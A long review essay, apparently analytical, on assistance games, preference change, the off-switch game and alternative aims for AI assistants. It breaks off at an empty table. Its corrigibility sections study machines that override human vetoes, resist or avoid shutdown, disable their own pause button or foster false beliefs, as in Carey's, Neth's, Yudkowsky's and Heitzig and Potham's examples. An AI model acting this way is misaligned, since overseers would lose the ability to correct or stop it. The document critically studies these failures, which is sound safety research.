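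Most of the standards protect Ana's taste here, but they do badly in other cases. If a user already believes in conspiracy theories, a system that follows his initial taste will feed him more of them, and convert him back if he starts to recover. Following someone's initial taste can also push him away from it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A machine that serves his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him miserable.

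Looking only one step ahead doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence either. Clickbait gets more attention now but reduces trust later, so a recommender that looks only one step ahead always chooses it. The standard of unambiguous desirability rules out results that any of the person's possible selves would consider worse than having no machine. But often the only policy that meets this standard is to do nothing, which is a poor result for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people.

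Developers already use some of these standards without having chosen them. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained on clicks come close to the real-time standard. RLHF comes closer to the final standard, because raters judge a response after it has affected them.

### Would more information settle it?

Armstrong and Mindermann's machine couldn't infer what a person wanted, but Carroll and colleagues assume that theirs is given every reward function and the effect of each action on θ. It has an exact description of what Ana wants now and what she would want later, but no instruction about which to serve. More observations of her would only confirm the scores of 10, 4, 15 and 2.

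A defender of assistance games might treat Ana's taste as part of the state of the world and keep a single reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues reply that this either amounts to the real-time standard or leaves open which taste should judge each step. They also prove that once somebody has decided how to score whole histories, an ordinary problem with one unchanging reward can express that decision. So a utility function can accommodate changing tastes, but Ana's tastes don't determine which function to use.

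In one of their examples, a recommender can show a user conspiracy theories, which he objects to now but would demand once he believed them. In another, a digital trainer can nudge a tired woman off the sofa, which she objects to now but would want once she felt energetic. Many people would want the recommender to hold back and the trainer to nudge, but the two problems are mathematically identical, so no rule based only on the mathematics can recommend both.

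The mathematics may leave out something important, such as the fact that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the cases, but doubt that designers could include everything relevant. Even with a full description, somebody would still have to decide that spreading falsehoods makes a change in a person's taste illegitimate and that encouraging exercise doesn't.

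Asking Ana whether she wants her taste changed works if her present and future selves agree. Here they don't. One could give her present self the final say, which is an attractive rule for adults but is still a rule about whose view counts. Another proposal comes from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, and Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, discuss it with approval. He would combine the values of a person's past, present and future selves, giving each some weight. If Ana's present taste has weight *p* and her future taste has the rest, leaving her alone is better when

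10p + 2(1 − p) > 4p + 15(1 − p)

which means that *p* must be above 13/19, or about 0.68. Nothing about Ana's tastes determines *p*.

The comparison also needs a common unit, as it did for Ana and Ben. Halving every score based on her future taste would leave the preferences those scores represent unchanged, but the threshold for *p* would fall to 0.52. The final-reward standard would even switch from favoring reshaping to opposing it, because reshaping would now score 7.5 against 10.

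### Specifications that stop changing

Spizzirri thinks specifying values becomes a problem at "closure", the point at which a specification stops changing in response to the process it governs, partly because a machine can change what the specification means. For example, developers might define consent as explicit approval and train an assistant to get it before acting. After months of friendly conversation with the assistant, a user may approve things she would once have refused. Her approval is still explicit, but it is no longer clear that she has freely consented.

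More frequent retraining wouldn't satisfy him. He distinguishes three levels of updating:

- **Periodic re-closure:** developers replace the specification from time to time, and the machine pursues a fixed target in between.
- **Continuous parameter updating:** the machine keeps adjusting its internal settings as it works, but its objective stays the same.
- **Constitutive developmental coupling:** continuing interaction forms the machine's values, and can change the concepts it uses to understand them.

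Only the last would count as open. An assistance game is not open in this sense, because the machine updates its beliefs about θ but always assumes that Ana has a utility function.

In his proposal, a machine would develop its values by dealing with people who respond to it morally, facing real consequences and taking part in moral discussion. It would also need to be able to revise its own concepts. He suspects that this requires a whole community, because a single supervisor would give the machine too narrow an education. He recommends the approach for autonomous systems, but accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a tool with a limited task, presumably including Ana's coffee machine. He leaves the design and experiments to later papers.

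### What makes a revision good?

An open machine would still need to tell a good revision from a bad one. Suppose an assistant must ask Ana before it spends her money, and after a year she approves every request without reading it. The assistant could conclude that consent now means pressing a button, or that it should insist on her reading the request. Both revisions respond to the same interaction with her, so choosing between them requires a view about what consent is for.

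Spizzirri relies on such a view himself. He wants the machine's values to resist manipulation, and he compares its development to a child's, in which psychologists can tell healthy changes in values from pathological ones. But they need some idea of healthy development to do so. The machine would also absorb the values of the people around it, as the robotic wheelchair learned how to behave from nearby pedestrians, so somebody would have to choose those people.

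Spizzirri makes a similar objection to the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's view that rational procedures construct moral truths. A designer might hope to give a machine the right procedure without listing any values, but Spizzirri replies that philosophers disagree about the procedure and that behavioural data can't show which one is correct. The same problem arises in choosing how to bring up a machine, so his own proposal also has a normative premise, and the relocation argument applies to it as much as to an assistance game.

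Spizzirri partly accepts this, saying that nothing can solve the is-ought problem in the philosophical sense. He claims only that continuing interaction stops a mistake from becoming permanent. That helps when people can see the mistake and object to it, but much less when the machine has changed the people who would have to object. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining the system may not free a user who has become a conspiracy theorist, because he will ask for more of the same content. Spizzirri also worries that the rules for monitoring an open machine could stop changing, and leaves that problem unsolved.

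*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layers that experience builds and rebuilds, and treats alignment as governing that process. Tomašev and colleagues summarise the idea as keeping a person's preferences coherent and grounded as they develop. Coherence isn't enough, because a conspiracy theorist's preferences can be perfectly coherent, so the proposal depends mostly on preferences being grounded, which needs a standard of its own.

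Tomašev and colleagues built a mathematical model of how assistants might affect the values of a whole society. In its simplest version, one person has values V, her assistant has a model M of those values, and E stands for the values that best suit current social conditions:

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

The person moves towards E at a rate set by *w*, but the assistant pulls her back towards its picture of her past values with strength α. It updates that picture at rate λ. If E moves at a steady speed *v*, she ends up behind it by a constant distance:

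lag = (v / w) × (1 + α/λ)

In the baseline simulations, α and λ are both 0.1, so by this formula the assistant doubles the lag. If it learned five times as fast, it would increase the lag by only 20%. The model also allows social conditions to follow people's values. If they do so at the same rate *w*, society changes at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce, or at a third of that speed with an assistant whose α equals λ.

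These results support Spizzirri's concern about outdated specifications, and they show that faster updating can help considerably even if the machine's objective stays the same. But the model treats every departure from E as a loss. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't distinguish useful changes in norms from harmful ones, such as the erosion of human rights protections. If norms were changing in a harmful way, the same lag in updating would protect people.

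The remedy they explore has the same limitation. They weaken the assistant's pull whenever the person's values are far from E, so that she can catch up. To do this, the assistant needs a measure of how far her values are from the ones that suit her society, and the equations treat those as the values she ought to move towards.

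## Does uncertainty about the utility function help when the model is wrong?

A machine's wrong model of Ana does limited damage if she can stop the machine before it acts on that model. Defenders of assistance games argue that the machine has a reason to let her stop it as long as it is unsure what she wants. On this view, the assumed utility function doesn't have to be exactly right, because people can correct the machine's mistakes.

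### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this argument into a very small assistance game. It responds to an old worry about machines with fixed objectives. A machine told to fetch coffee needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

In the game, the machine has an act in mind that is worth U to Ana. She knows U, but the machine has only probabilities for it. The machine moves first and has three options:

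- **Act:** it goes ahead without giving Ana a chance to object, and both receive U.
- **Switch off:** it shuts itself down, and both receive 0.
- **Defer:** it tells Ana what it proposes and waits. She either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If Ana never makes mistakes, she will approve the act when it is good and block it when it is bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the machine should defer.

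The paper's first theorem generalises this. If the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the other two options. If the machine also assigns some probability to the act being good and some to its being bad, deferring is strictly better. Here deferring beats acting by 4, the expected loss that Ana prevents.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on the value of information, which shows that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by getting free information before choosing. Here, Ana's decision reveals whether U is above or below zero. Even if the machine is 99% sure the act is good, deferring has an expected value of 9.9, compared with 9.8 for acting.

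Waiting helps only because Ana's decision depends on U. If lightning switched the machine off at random half the time instead, waiting would be worth only 1, compared with 2 for acting at once.

### When Ana makes mistakes

Suppose Ana gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the act is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. If the machine is 99% sure that the act is good, deferring is worth 9.9 − 10*e* and acting is worth 9.8. It then defers only if *e* is below 0.01. When a good act gains as much as a bad one loses, the machine defers as long as it estimates that Ana is less likely to be wrong than the machine is.

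Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that deference should depend on competence. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. For adults, they assume noisy rationality. In the example above, the machine defers at 60% confidence if β is above about 0.04, but at 99% confidence it defers only if β is above about 0.46. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that Ana's behaviour alone can't even establish that β is positive.

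A designer can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. In the paper's calculations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of deferring for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes:

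P(good) × P(she approves a good act) × average gain − P(bad) × P(she approves a bad act) × average loss

(This is the formula in their proof. The theorem as printed has the probability that she rejects a bad act in the second term.)

By the formula, a machine that is confident its act is good has more reason to bypass a cautious supervisor than a careless one, because a supervisor's rate of blocking good acts affects the value of deferring much more than her rate of approving bad ones. At 99% confidence, acting without deferring is worth 9.8. Deferring to someone who approves half of all bad acts but never blocks a good one is worth 9.9 − 0.05 = 9.85, so the machine defers. Deferring to someone who catches every bad act but also blocks 2% of good ones is worth only about 9.7, so it doesn't.

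### Confident in the wrong model

In all these calculations, the machine uses its own estimates of U and *e*. It gets them from the assumed utility function and rationality model, which critics say may be wrong.

Suppose Ana is trying to give up caffeine and keeps failing. A machine can swap her morning tea for coffee, and it initially gives equal odds to the swap being worth 1 or −1 to her. It assumes noisy rationality with β at 1, so it expects her choices to be right about 73% of the time and starts by deferring to her. After she orders coffee twice, it puts the probability that she would rather have coffee at 88%. It now estimates its own chance of being wrong at 12% and hers at 27%, so it makes the swap without asking. Even if it did ask and she said no, it would still put the probability that she wanted the coffee at 73%.

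This machine never ruled out that Ana would rather have tea. It mistakenly treats her lapses and her refusal as equally good evidence, and each further lapse makes it more confident.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) puts the error in the reward function instead. In one of its games, a machine chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values are equally likely, and the human, who knows θ, recommends an act. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, which makes the machine calculate the −50 as +54. A machine with this error takes the risky act whatever the human recommends, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1.

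In 5% of games, the machine is faulty and θ is 1. These games lower the human's average payoff by 2.5, and the other 95% can raise it by at most 1.9, so her average payoff is negative. Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty machine ignores that order too.

The faulty machine is still uncertain about θ, as it should be under the theory, but no value of θ would change its choice. Carey explains that the earlier theorems don't apply because they require the machine to have correct beliefs about θ given the evidence. A machine that interprets the evidence through the wrong reward function may never reach those correct beliefs. He adds that a wrong prior or discount rate can cause similar problems.

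Smitha Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a machine shouldn't always obey people who make mistakes. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the resulting debate as one over whether treating a shutdown order as evidence is a feature or a bug of these machines. It is a feature only if the machine's model is right, and a machine with a wrong model may have no way to tell that it is wrong.

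### Listening without obeying

Even a small chance of a wrong answer can stop a machine from deferring. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) imagines a machine deciding whether to book a hotel for its user. It estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it assigns a 90% probability to her wanting the hotel. Booking has an expected value of 40, and deferring to a user who always answers correctly is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability *e*, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, so the machine books without asking if *e* is above about 1.2%.

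With equal stakes, the limit at 90% confidence would be 10%. It is much lower here because a bad booking loses only 5 on average, while a good one gains 45. Errors could occur if the machine mishears the user, or if she deceives herself or misleads it for strategic reasons. Neth grants that an error rate above 1% may be too pessimistic, but points out that a similar example works for any rate above zero if the machine is confident enough.

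Suppose *e* is 2% and the user says no. The probability that she really wants the hotel falls from 90% to about 16%, but booking it still has an expected value of about 2.8 because the gain if she wants it is much larger than the loss if she doesn't. A machine free to choose after hearing her answer would book the hotel anyway. Good's theorem guarantees only that the machine can't expect to lose by hearing the answer, not that it will do what she asks.

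Neth also questions whether advanced machines would satisfy the theorem's assumptions. A machine may have reason to avoid information if it gives extra weight to bad outcomes, uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones, or isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify the reward function exactly. But when answers can be misleading, whether the machine defers depends on its prior, which Neth expects to be just as hard to get right. His criticism resembles the relocation argument, except that it concerns a technical difficulty rather than a judgement about values.

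### When the machine has learned all it can

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a machine will stop deferring once it has learned all it can about its objective. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with a deliberately absurd machine that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, and is unsure only which colour that is.

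Suppose the machine assigns equal probability to people preferring red or blue, and scores 10 for making paperclips in the colour they prefer and 0 for the other colour. Guessing has an expected score of 5. If the machine lets people switch it off, they will make other things in their favourite colour, which it scores at 6, so switching off is better than guessing. But learning the colour before making the paperclips scores 10. Because the machine can predict that it will learn the colour, it already has a reason to stay on.

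Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a related limitation of their game, in which Ana's decision is the machine's only source of information about U. They noted that a machine with other sources might use those instead and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what other information is available to the machine and on how well its confidence matches its accuracy (its calibration).

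In an exchange published with the 2022 article, Stuart Russell replied to Yudkowsky that the example works only because the machine assigns zero probability to every utility function that doesn't involve paperclips. He said a sensible machine would start with a broad prior and narrow it gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission while it still had something to learn. If it ended up with a slightly wrong function that still gave people 99.9% of the possible utility, they would probably be far better off than without the machine.

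Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops asking when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort, and that this can happen long before it is certain. He believes that by then, any learning rule people can currently write down would have led the machine to an objective far from human values. The article suggests that the two men really disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

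Russell is right that the paperclip machine has an absurd prior, but the machine that swapped Ana's tea for coffee went wrong without one. His 99.9% figure measures how much people would lose, not how wrong the function is. A small error in a model can have large effects, as when a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.89 hid a reward as large as the one for the coffee. But Yudkowsky's claim about every rule that people can currently write down is an unproven prediction.

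The article also makes a version of the relocation argument. Designers who wanted to avoid getting a person's preferences right the first time must instead get the rules for inferring them right the first time. Russell replies that if someone asks for the square root of a huge number, writing down a method and proving it correct is real progress. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves.

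There is no check on an inferred utility function comparable to checking a square root by squaring it. Ana's objection could serve as a check, but not if the machine treats it as just another piece of noisy evidence.

### A better-informed person

In the examples so far, a machine stopped deferring because it had a wrong model, doubted Ana's answers or could learn in some other way. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) showed that a machine may have reason not to defer even when its model is right and the human is perfectly rational, simply because each of them knows something the other doesn't.

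In one of their examples, a machine writes code to delete some files for its user. The code is equally likely to be of type A or type B, and only the machine knows which. The user's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the machine can't see the version. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
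| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the user can see only whether her version starts with 1 or 2. The best plan is for the machine to always ask and for her to approve only if she has version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1.

If she can see the full version number, the machine defers to her less under the best plan. It runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B. She can then infer from being asked that the code is type B, so she can refuse on version 1.0 and approve on the other two. The average payoff rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the machine still asked every time.

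She is better off by the game's own measure, so it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoffs may not capture everything she cares about, partly because the usual reward functions can't express some preferences. Suppose she really loses 10, not 2, when type A code runs on version 1.1. The new plan then gives her an average payoff of 0, and the machine never asks her about the harmful code. If it had asked every time, she could have refused on both versions that start with 1 and kept an average payoff of 1.

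They also prove that always deferring is an optimal policy if the human knows everything the machine knows, and that never deferring is optimal if the machine knows everything the human knows. The second result is awkward for anyone who wants to rely on the off-switch game to control a machine that knows far more than people do.

### Repairing the incentive

Some of these failures are fairly easy to fix. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, consider a game of 100 rounds in which one act is worth −1 and another is worth 1. The machine proposes the first act, and the human tells it to shut down. In a game with one round it would obey, but here it can expect to do better by staying on and finding out about the other act. Freedman and Gleave solve this by letting the human say "wait" as well as "shut down". She will say "wait" if another act is worth trying, so the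 machine can infer from "shut down" that there is nothing useful left to do.

The repair relies on her giving the right answer, and Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more mistakes as the machine's plans get longer. Asking about one small step at a time would help, but each question takes up her time. At 99% confidence, the machine gained only 0.1 by deferring in the first example, so it would stop asking if the loss from asking were greater than that. Freedman and Gleave don't think stopping is always bad, because a household robot that asked permission before rinsing every plate would be practically useless.

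Russell's remedy for wrong models is a prior that excludes nothing, but the machine still has to weight each possibility. Wängberg and colleagues show that someone who errs with probability *e* is equivalent to a rational person whose utility function is reversed with probability *e*. If a machine thought Ana equally likely to pursue what she wants or its opposite, *e* would be 0.5. In the first example, deferring would then be worth 1 and acting 2, so the machine would ignore her. A prior that includes the reversed utility function therefore supports deference only if somebody has already decided that people mostly pursue what they want. Carey adds that reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable, so designers would need approximations, which could contain their own errors.

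Another reply is to model human error more carefully. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats people as only partly rational. It warns against building assistants on learning methods that ignore uncertainty, and asks whether designers could choose priors that favour deferring. Such a prior might work, but it would present the designer's wish to stay in control as a belief about Ana.

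A designer could also make the machine believe that Ana never makes mistakes. It would then defer to her even if she often made them. But Freedman and Gleave point out that if she approved a harmful plan by mistake, the machine would take her approval as proof that the plan was good. Neth adds that a machine with such a poor understanding of psychology would do badly at many other tasks.

Milli and colleagues proposed a test that would catch some wrong models. The machine obeys for a trial period while checking how well its model predicts the human's orders, and if the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying afterward. Carey gives a case the test would miss, in which a machine treats a good act and a bad act as the same. It predicts the human's orders perfectly because she always orders the good act, but after the trial it performs the bad one every time.

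### Deference as a separate requirement

Carey concludes that shutdown shouldn't depend on the machine having the right prior and reward function. He would prefer a small module that checks for shutdown orders, is simple enough for its designers to verify, and works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. In a version of his game where the machine always obeys a shutdown order, the human's expected utility is 0.9 instead of negative.

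A faulty machine that would obey a shutdown order may still have a reason to avoid receiving one. Carey tried to remove this incentive by changing the rewards. When he gave the machine a large reward for shutting down, it did so even when it was working properly, and the human gained nothing. When he gave it exactly the reward it would otherwise have received, a trivial benefit from avoiding the order was enough to bring the incentive back.

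*The shutdown problem* (2024) suggests that this difficulty is general. Its three theorems show that agents satisfying some conditions that seem harmless will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when they have to give up something they value to do so.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives deference its own utility term and ranks it lexicographically above the task. Keeping the switch available, telling the truth and avoiding large side effects also have separate terms. He proves that the machine defers as it should in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game. Over many rounds, the probability of a violation stays within a limit even if the machine has learned each term with a small error. But he proves that if an attacker can modify the machine, no general procedure can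 determine whether it will ever stop being correctable.

Developers could also reward deference during training and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown. *The Veto Variable* credits this idea to Christiano and considers it plausible that this would produce stable deference, though it might not carry over to situations unlike those in training.

In all these proposals, the machine's reason to defer no longer depends on its estimate of what Ana wants, so a wrong utility function is less dangerous. But the designer now has to decide whose orders the machine should obey. A driverless car that put obedience first would stop on the motorway if a toddler told it to, unless someone had excluded toddlers from the people it obeys.

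## What could an assistant aim at instead of a utility function?

A machine that reliably obeys shutdown orders still needs a goal when nobody is giving it orders. Some researchers propose replacing a person's utility function with another aim, such as the norms of the machine's role, the range of things the person can do, or a fuller account of what the person values. These proposals avoid some of the problems with utility functions, but each needs its own normative premise.

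An example shows how they differ. Ana hasn't slept for two nights, and at 11 p.m. she asks her assistant to help her work through a third night to finish a report by morning.

### The norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost on one scale. They argue that a general assistant, which works with someone over a long time and in many settings, should meet the standards of a good assistant instead of maximising that person's preferences.

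They suggest that those standards might include being uncertain about what the person wants, an idea they take from assistance games. When she faces a hard choice, such as the one between law and philosophy, a good assistant helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is better. It recognises that her values can matter more than her latest request, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It also considers other people, so it may refuse to help her harm them.

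Developers could train an assistant this way with methods they already use. In RLHF, raters usually judge which response is more helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they would like for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers who say they are teaching a model human preferences are mostly teaching it the norms of a role, and that the preferences are only data about those norms. The assistant still has to learn how Ana likes her coffee, but her preferences no longer define good assistance.

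The data can mislead if developers ask the wrong people or the wrong question. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories. That is good evidence about enjoyment, but if the question is what the model ought to do, the copyright holders should perhaps have a veto. And if most raters overlook a form of discrimination, a model trained to weight all raters equally will learn to overlook it too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people most affected, a judgement that developers can't derive from the ratings.

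### Who sets the norms?

Their answer is contractualist, meaning that a norm gets its authority from fair agreement among the people it affects. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, nobody could reasonably reject the principle. Different systems would have different standards. For example, a driverless car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would avoid harmful language. People can agree on such rules without agreeing on what makes a life go well, and even a selfish developer can gain from rules that restrain its competitors.

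The premise that fair agreement makes a norm binding needs an account of fairness, because the result of a negotiation depends on what happens if it fails. Suppose Ana and Ben have to decide how late the office assistant may send them messages. Ana wants it to stop at six, and Ben at midnight. If one person's preferred time applies by default, that person has no reason to compromise. If neither can use the assistant until they agree, both have a reason to settle, perhaps on nine. Their preferences don't determine which default is fair.

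Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention the view that it is enough for everyone to end up better off than at a fair starting point, but they lean towards requiring reasons that each person could accept. They leave the details to political philosophy.

They are less worried about cases in which no agreement is possible. If a system hardly affects anyone else, people can each run their own. If it affects others greatly, disagreement could lead to conflict or exploitation, but they hope people would at least settle on minimum safety standards. Where real negotiation would take too long, the machine could follow the norms people would have agreed on.

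That last suggestion brings back some of the old difficulty, because a developer predicting what Ana and Ben would have agreed on is again modelling what they want. But Ana and Ben could read the resulting rule and object to it, which is much harder with an inferred reward function.

Nobody currently negotiates most of these norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that fair agreement would require democratic bodies with real authority over AI systems and wider participation in designing them. Smart and colleagues see a risk that people could instead have fewer ways to contest the values a model learns, because researchers increasingly use language models in place of human raters.

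### Keeping options open

A machine could also try to increase what Ana is able to do, without trying to work out what she wants. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed a measure of this called empowerment, which is the largest amount of information that someone's actions can carry about what happens next. If Ana has four buttons and each reliably opens a different door, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the buttons open the same door, it drops to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If none of the buttons does anything, it is zero.

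Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use a version called effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does, so a door that Ana never opens adds nothing to it. Their machine learns to make two predictions of the future, one that uses Ana's latest action and one that doesn't. Its reward is how much her action improves the prediction, because a larger improvement means she has more influence.

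The test of the method used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook trained by imitation in place of a real person. In a cramped kitchen, the cook and assistant together scored 91.3 with the empowering assistant, 69.3 with an assistant that moved at random, and 39.2 with one that tried to infer the cook's reward. The empowering assistant also scored highest in the other two kitchens.

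Myers and colleagues also proved a link between empowerment and reward. If the person is noisily rational, every state is reachable and the machine looks far enough ahead, then

√E ≤ (β / e) × J

where E is her effective empowerment, J is her average reward and e is about 2.718. Raising E therefore raises the minimum that J can be.

However, J is an average over possible reward functions, which the theorem assumes are spread evenly over all the states of the world, so being at home counts no more than being in any other state. A machine can therefore raise the average while making it harder for Ana to reach the one place she wants to go. The theorem's normative premise is that all possible goals matter equally, and hardly anyone thinks their own goals matter no more than any other possible goal.

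### An assistant that stops at the decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to writing code. When a programmer types something predictable, she has little influence on the result, so the assistant should type it for her and stop when she reaches a real decision.

In training, a language model estimates the probability of each stretch of an existing program, and the assistant learns to suggest the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5, the first three together have a probability of 0.86, and all four have a probability of 0.43. With a threshold of 0.8, roughly the one used in the simulations, the assistant suggests the first three words and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

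Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained model limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which. The threshold was much lower here, about 0.06, because people in a pilot study had preferred it.

| | Empowering assistant | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for use in practice | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
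| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People preferred the empowering assistant, though by these figures each person accepted only about 17 of its suggestions, compared with about 21 from the untrained model. They may have liked having more control or just being interrupted less, and the study can't show which. In simulations, a language model acting as the programmer solved far more problems with the empowering assistant than with assistants trained on suggestions of fixed or random length. All the tasks were competition problems, and Ellis and colleagues note that ordinary code can be very different.

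They expect the method to extend to assistants that take predictable actions on a person's behalf, which is riskier. If Ana always clicks "accept" on privacy notices, the assistant would predict her click and make it for her. But a predictable choice can still be important, and Ana might have started reading the notices next week.

### Counting the goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure power by the goals a person could achieve. Their machine has no beliefs about what Ana's goals actually are. For each goal *g* on a list, it estimates the probability V(g) that she would succeed if she pursued it, and then calculates

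W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

They set ζ at 2, which favours reliable options. Two goals that Ana can achieve with certainty give her log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Four goals that she can achieve half the time each give her log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

Because the machine allows for human error, it doesn't offer as many options as possible. Suppose each option serves a different goal and Ana is noisily rational with β = 2. Her power is highest with six options. She then picks the right one about 60% of the time, which gives her log₂(6 × 0.60²), or about 1.1 bits. With twenty options she is right 28% of the time, and her power falls to about 0.6 bits.

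Heitzig and Potham also decided how the machine should share power between people. In their formula, if Ben already has at least two options, giving him more can't make up for reducing Ana's options from two to one. The rule is attractive, but it is a view about justice that they built in. In all five training runs of a small test, the machine learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way of a simulated person whose goal it didn't know.

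The machine's behaviour depends heavily on the list of goals. Suppose it can either unlock a cupboard with eight mugs of different colours or get Ana two job offers. If drinking from each mug is a separate goal, the cupboard gives her 3 bits and the jobs only 1. If the list ignores colour, the cupboard gives her nothing to choose between. Somebody therefore has to decide which differences between outcomes matter, as they would when defining a utility function.

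### When more options are worse

Even with a sensible list, people often have good reasons to reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. Nobody would want an assistant to discourage them for that reason. Ana might ask her assistant to lock the coffee away until she has gone a month without caffeine. An assistant that maximises her options has a reason to refuse, unless it predicts that the habit will limit her more later.

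Looking further ahead can create other problems. Heitzig and Potham expect their machine to give someone the means to harm herself only if it estimates that she is rational enough and probably won't. It might also encourage false beliefs about how other people will behave if those beliefs help everyone achieve more, or disable its own pause button if it estimates that it is very useful to people. They say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase people's total power, but this defence assumes that power is what matters.

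Designers also have to decide whose power to increase. Myers and colleagues warn that someone could reverse the sign of the objective and use it to handicap political opponents.

### Describing what people value

The third proposal is that an assistant should still learn from people, but learn more than a ranking. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls for "thick models of value", which would represent why something matters to a person and separate her values from cravings, fads and social pressure. For example, an assistant asked about health might work out that the user cares more about vitality and joy than about living as long as possible.

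Economists already try to clean up preferences, for example by ignoring choices influenced by addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that a preference ordering can't show which choices to ignore, so the economists must rely on a view about what is good for people. They add that even choosing which questions to ask requires some theory of values. To learn whether Ana values integrity, a designer has to know that integrity tends to show when keeping a promise becomes difficult.

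In an earlier paper, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested one way of collecting such values. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria for choosing that are "not merely instrumental". If Ana is choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, she needs one that is open, but she values one where they can talk intimately.

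A chatbot interviews people about what matters in a particular situation and records each value on a card. Participants then compare pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation. Their judgments form a "moral graph" that links each card to the ones people judged wiser. In one situation, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked for advice. Some participants wanted the assistant to help her reach her own decision without imposing any agenda, while others wanted it to help her find people with more life experience.

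In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value didn't come out as the wisest. These figures are encouraging for such divisive questions, but they measure satisfaction with the process. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work, and Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

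The graph rests on the premise that a value is better if participants judge it wiser, so in a profession that admires overwork, the winning card might praise endurance. Edelman and colleagues want to limit what can count as a value without telling people which values to hold, much as a grammar limits sentences without determining what anyone says. But setting these limits involves some choice among values. For example, Ana's daily morning coffee with Ben could be an addiction, a way of keeping up a friendship, or both, and the model needs a standard for telling them apart.

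### Ana's third night

None of these papers discusses Ana's request, but their principles suggest how each kind of assistant would respond.

| Assistant | Likely response | Ground |
|---|---|---|
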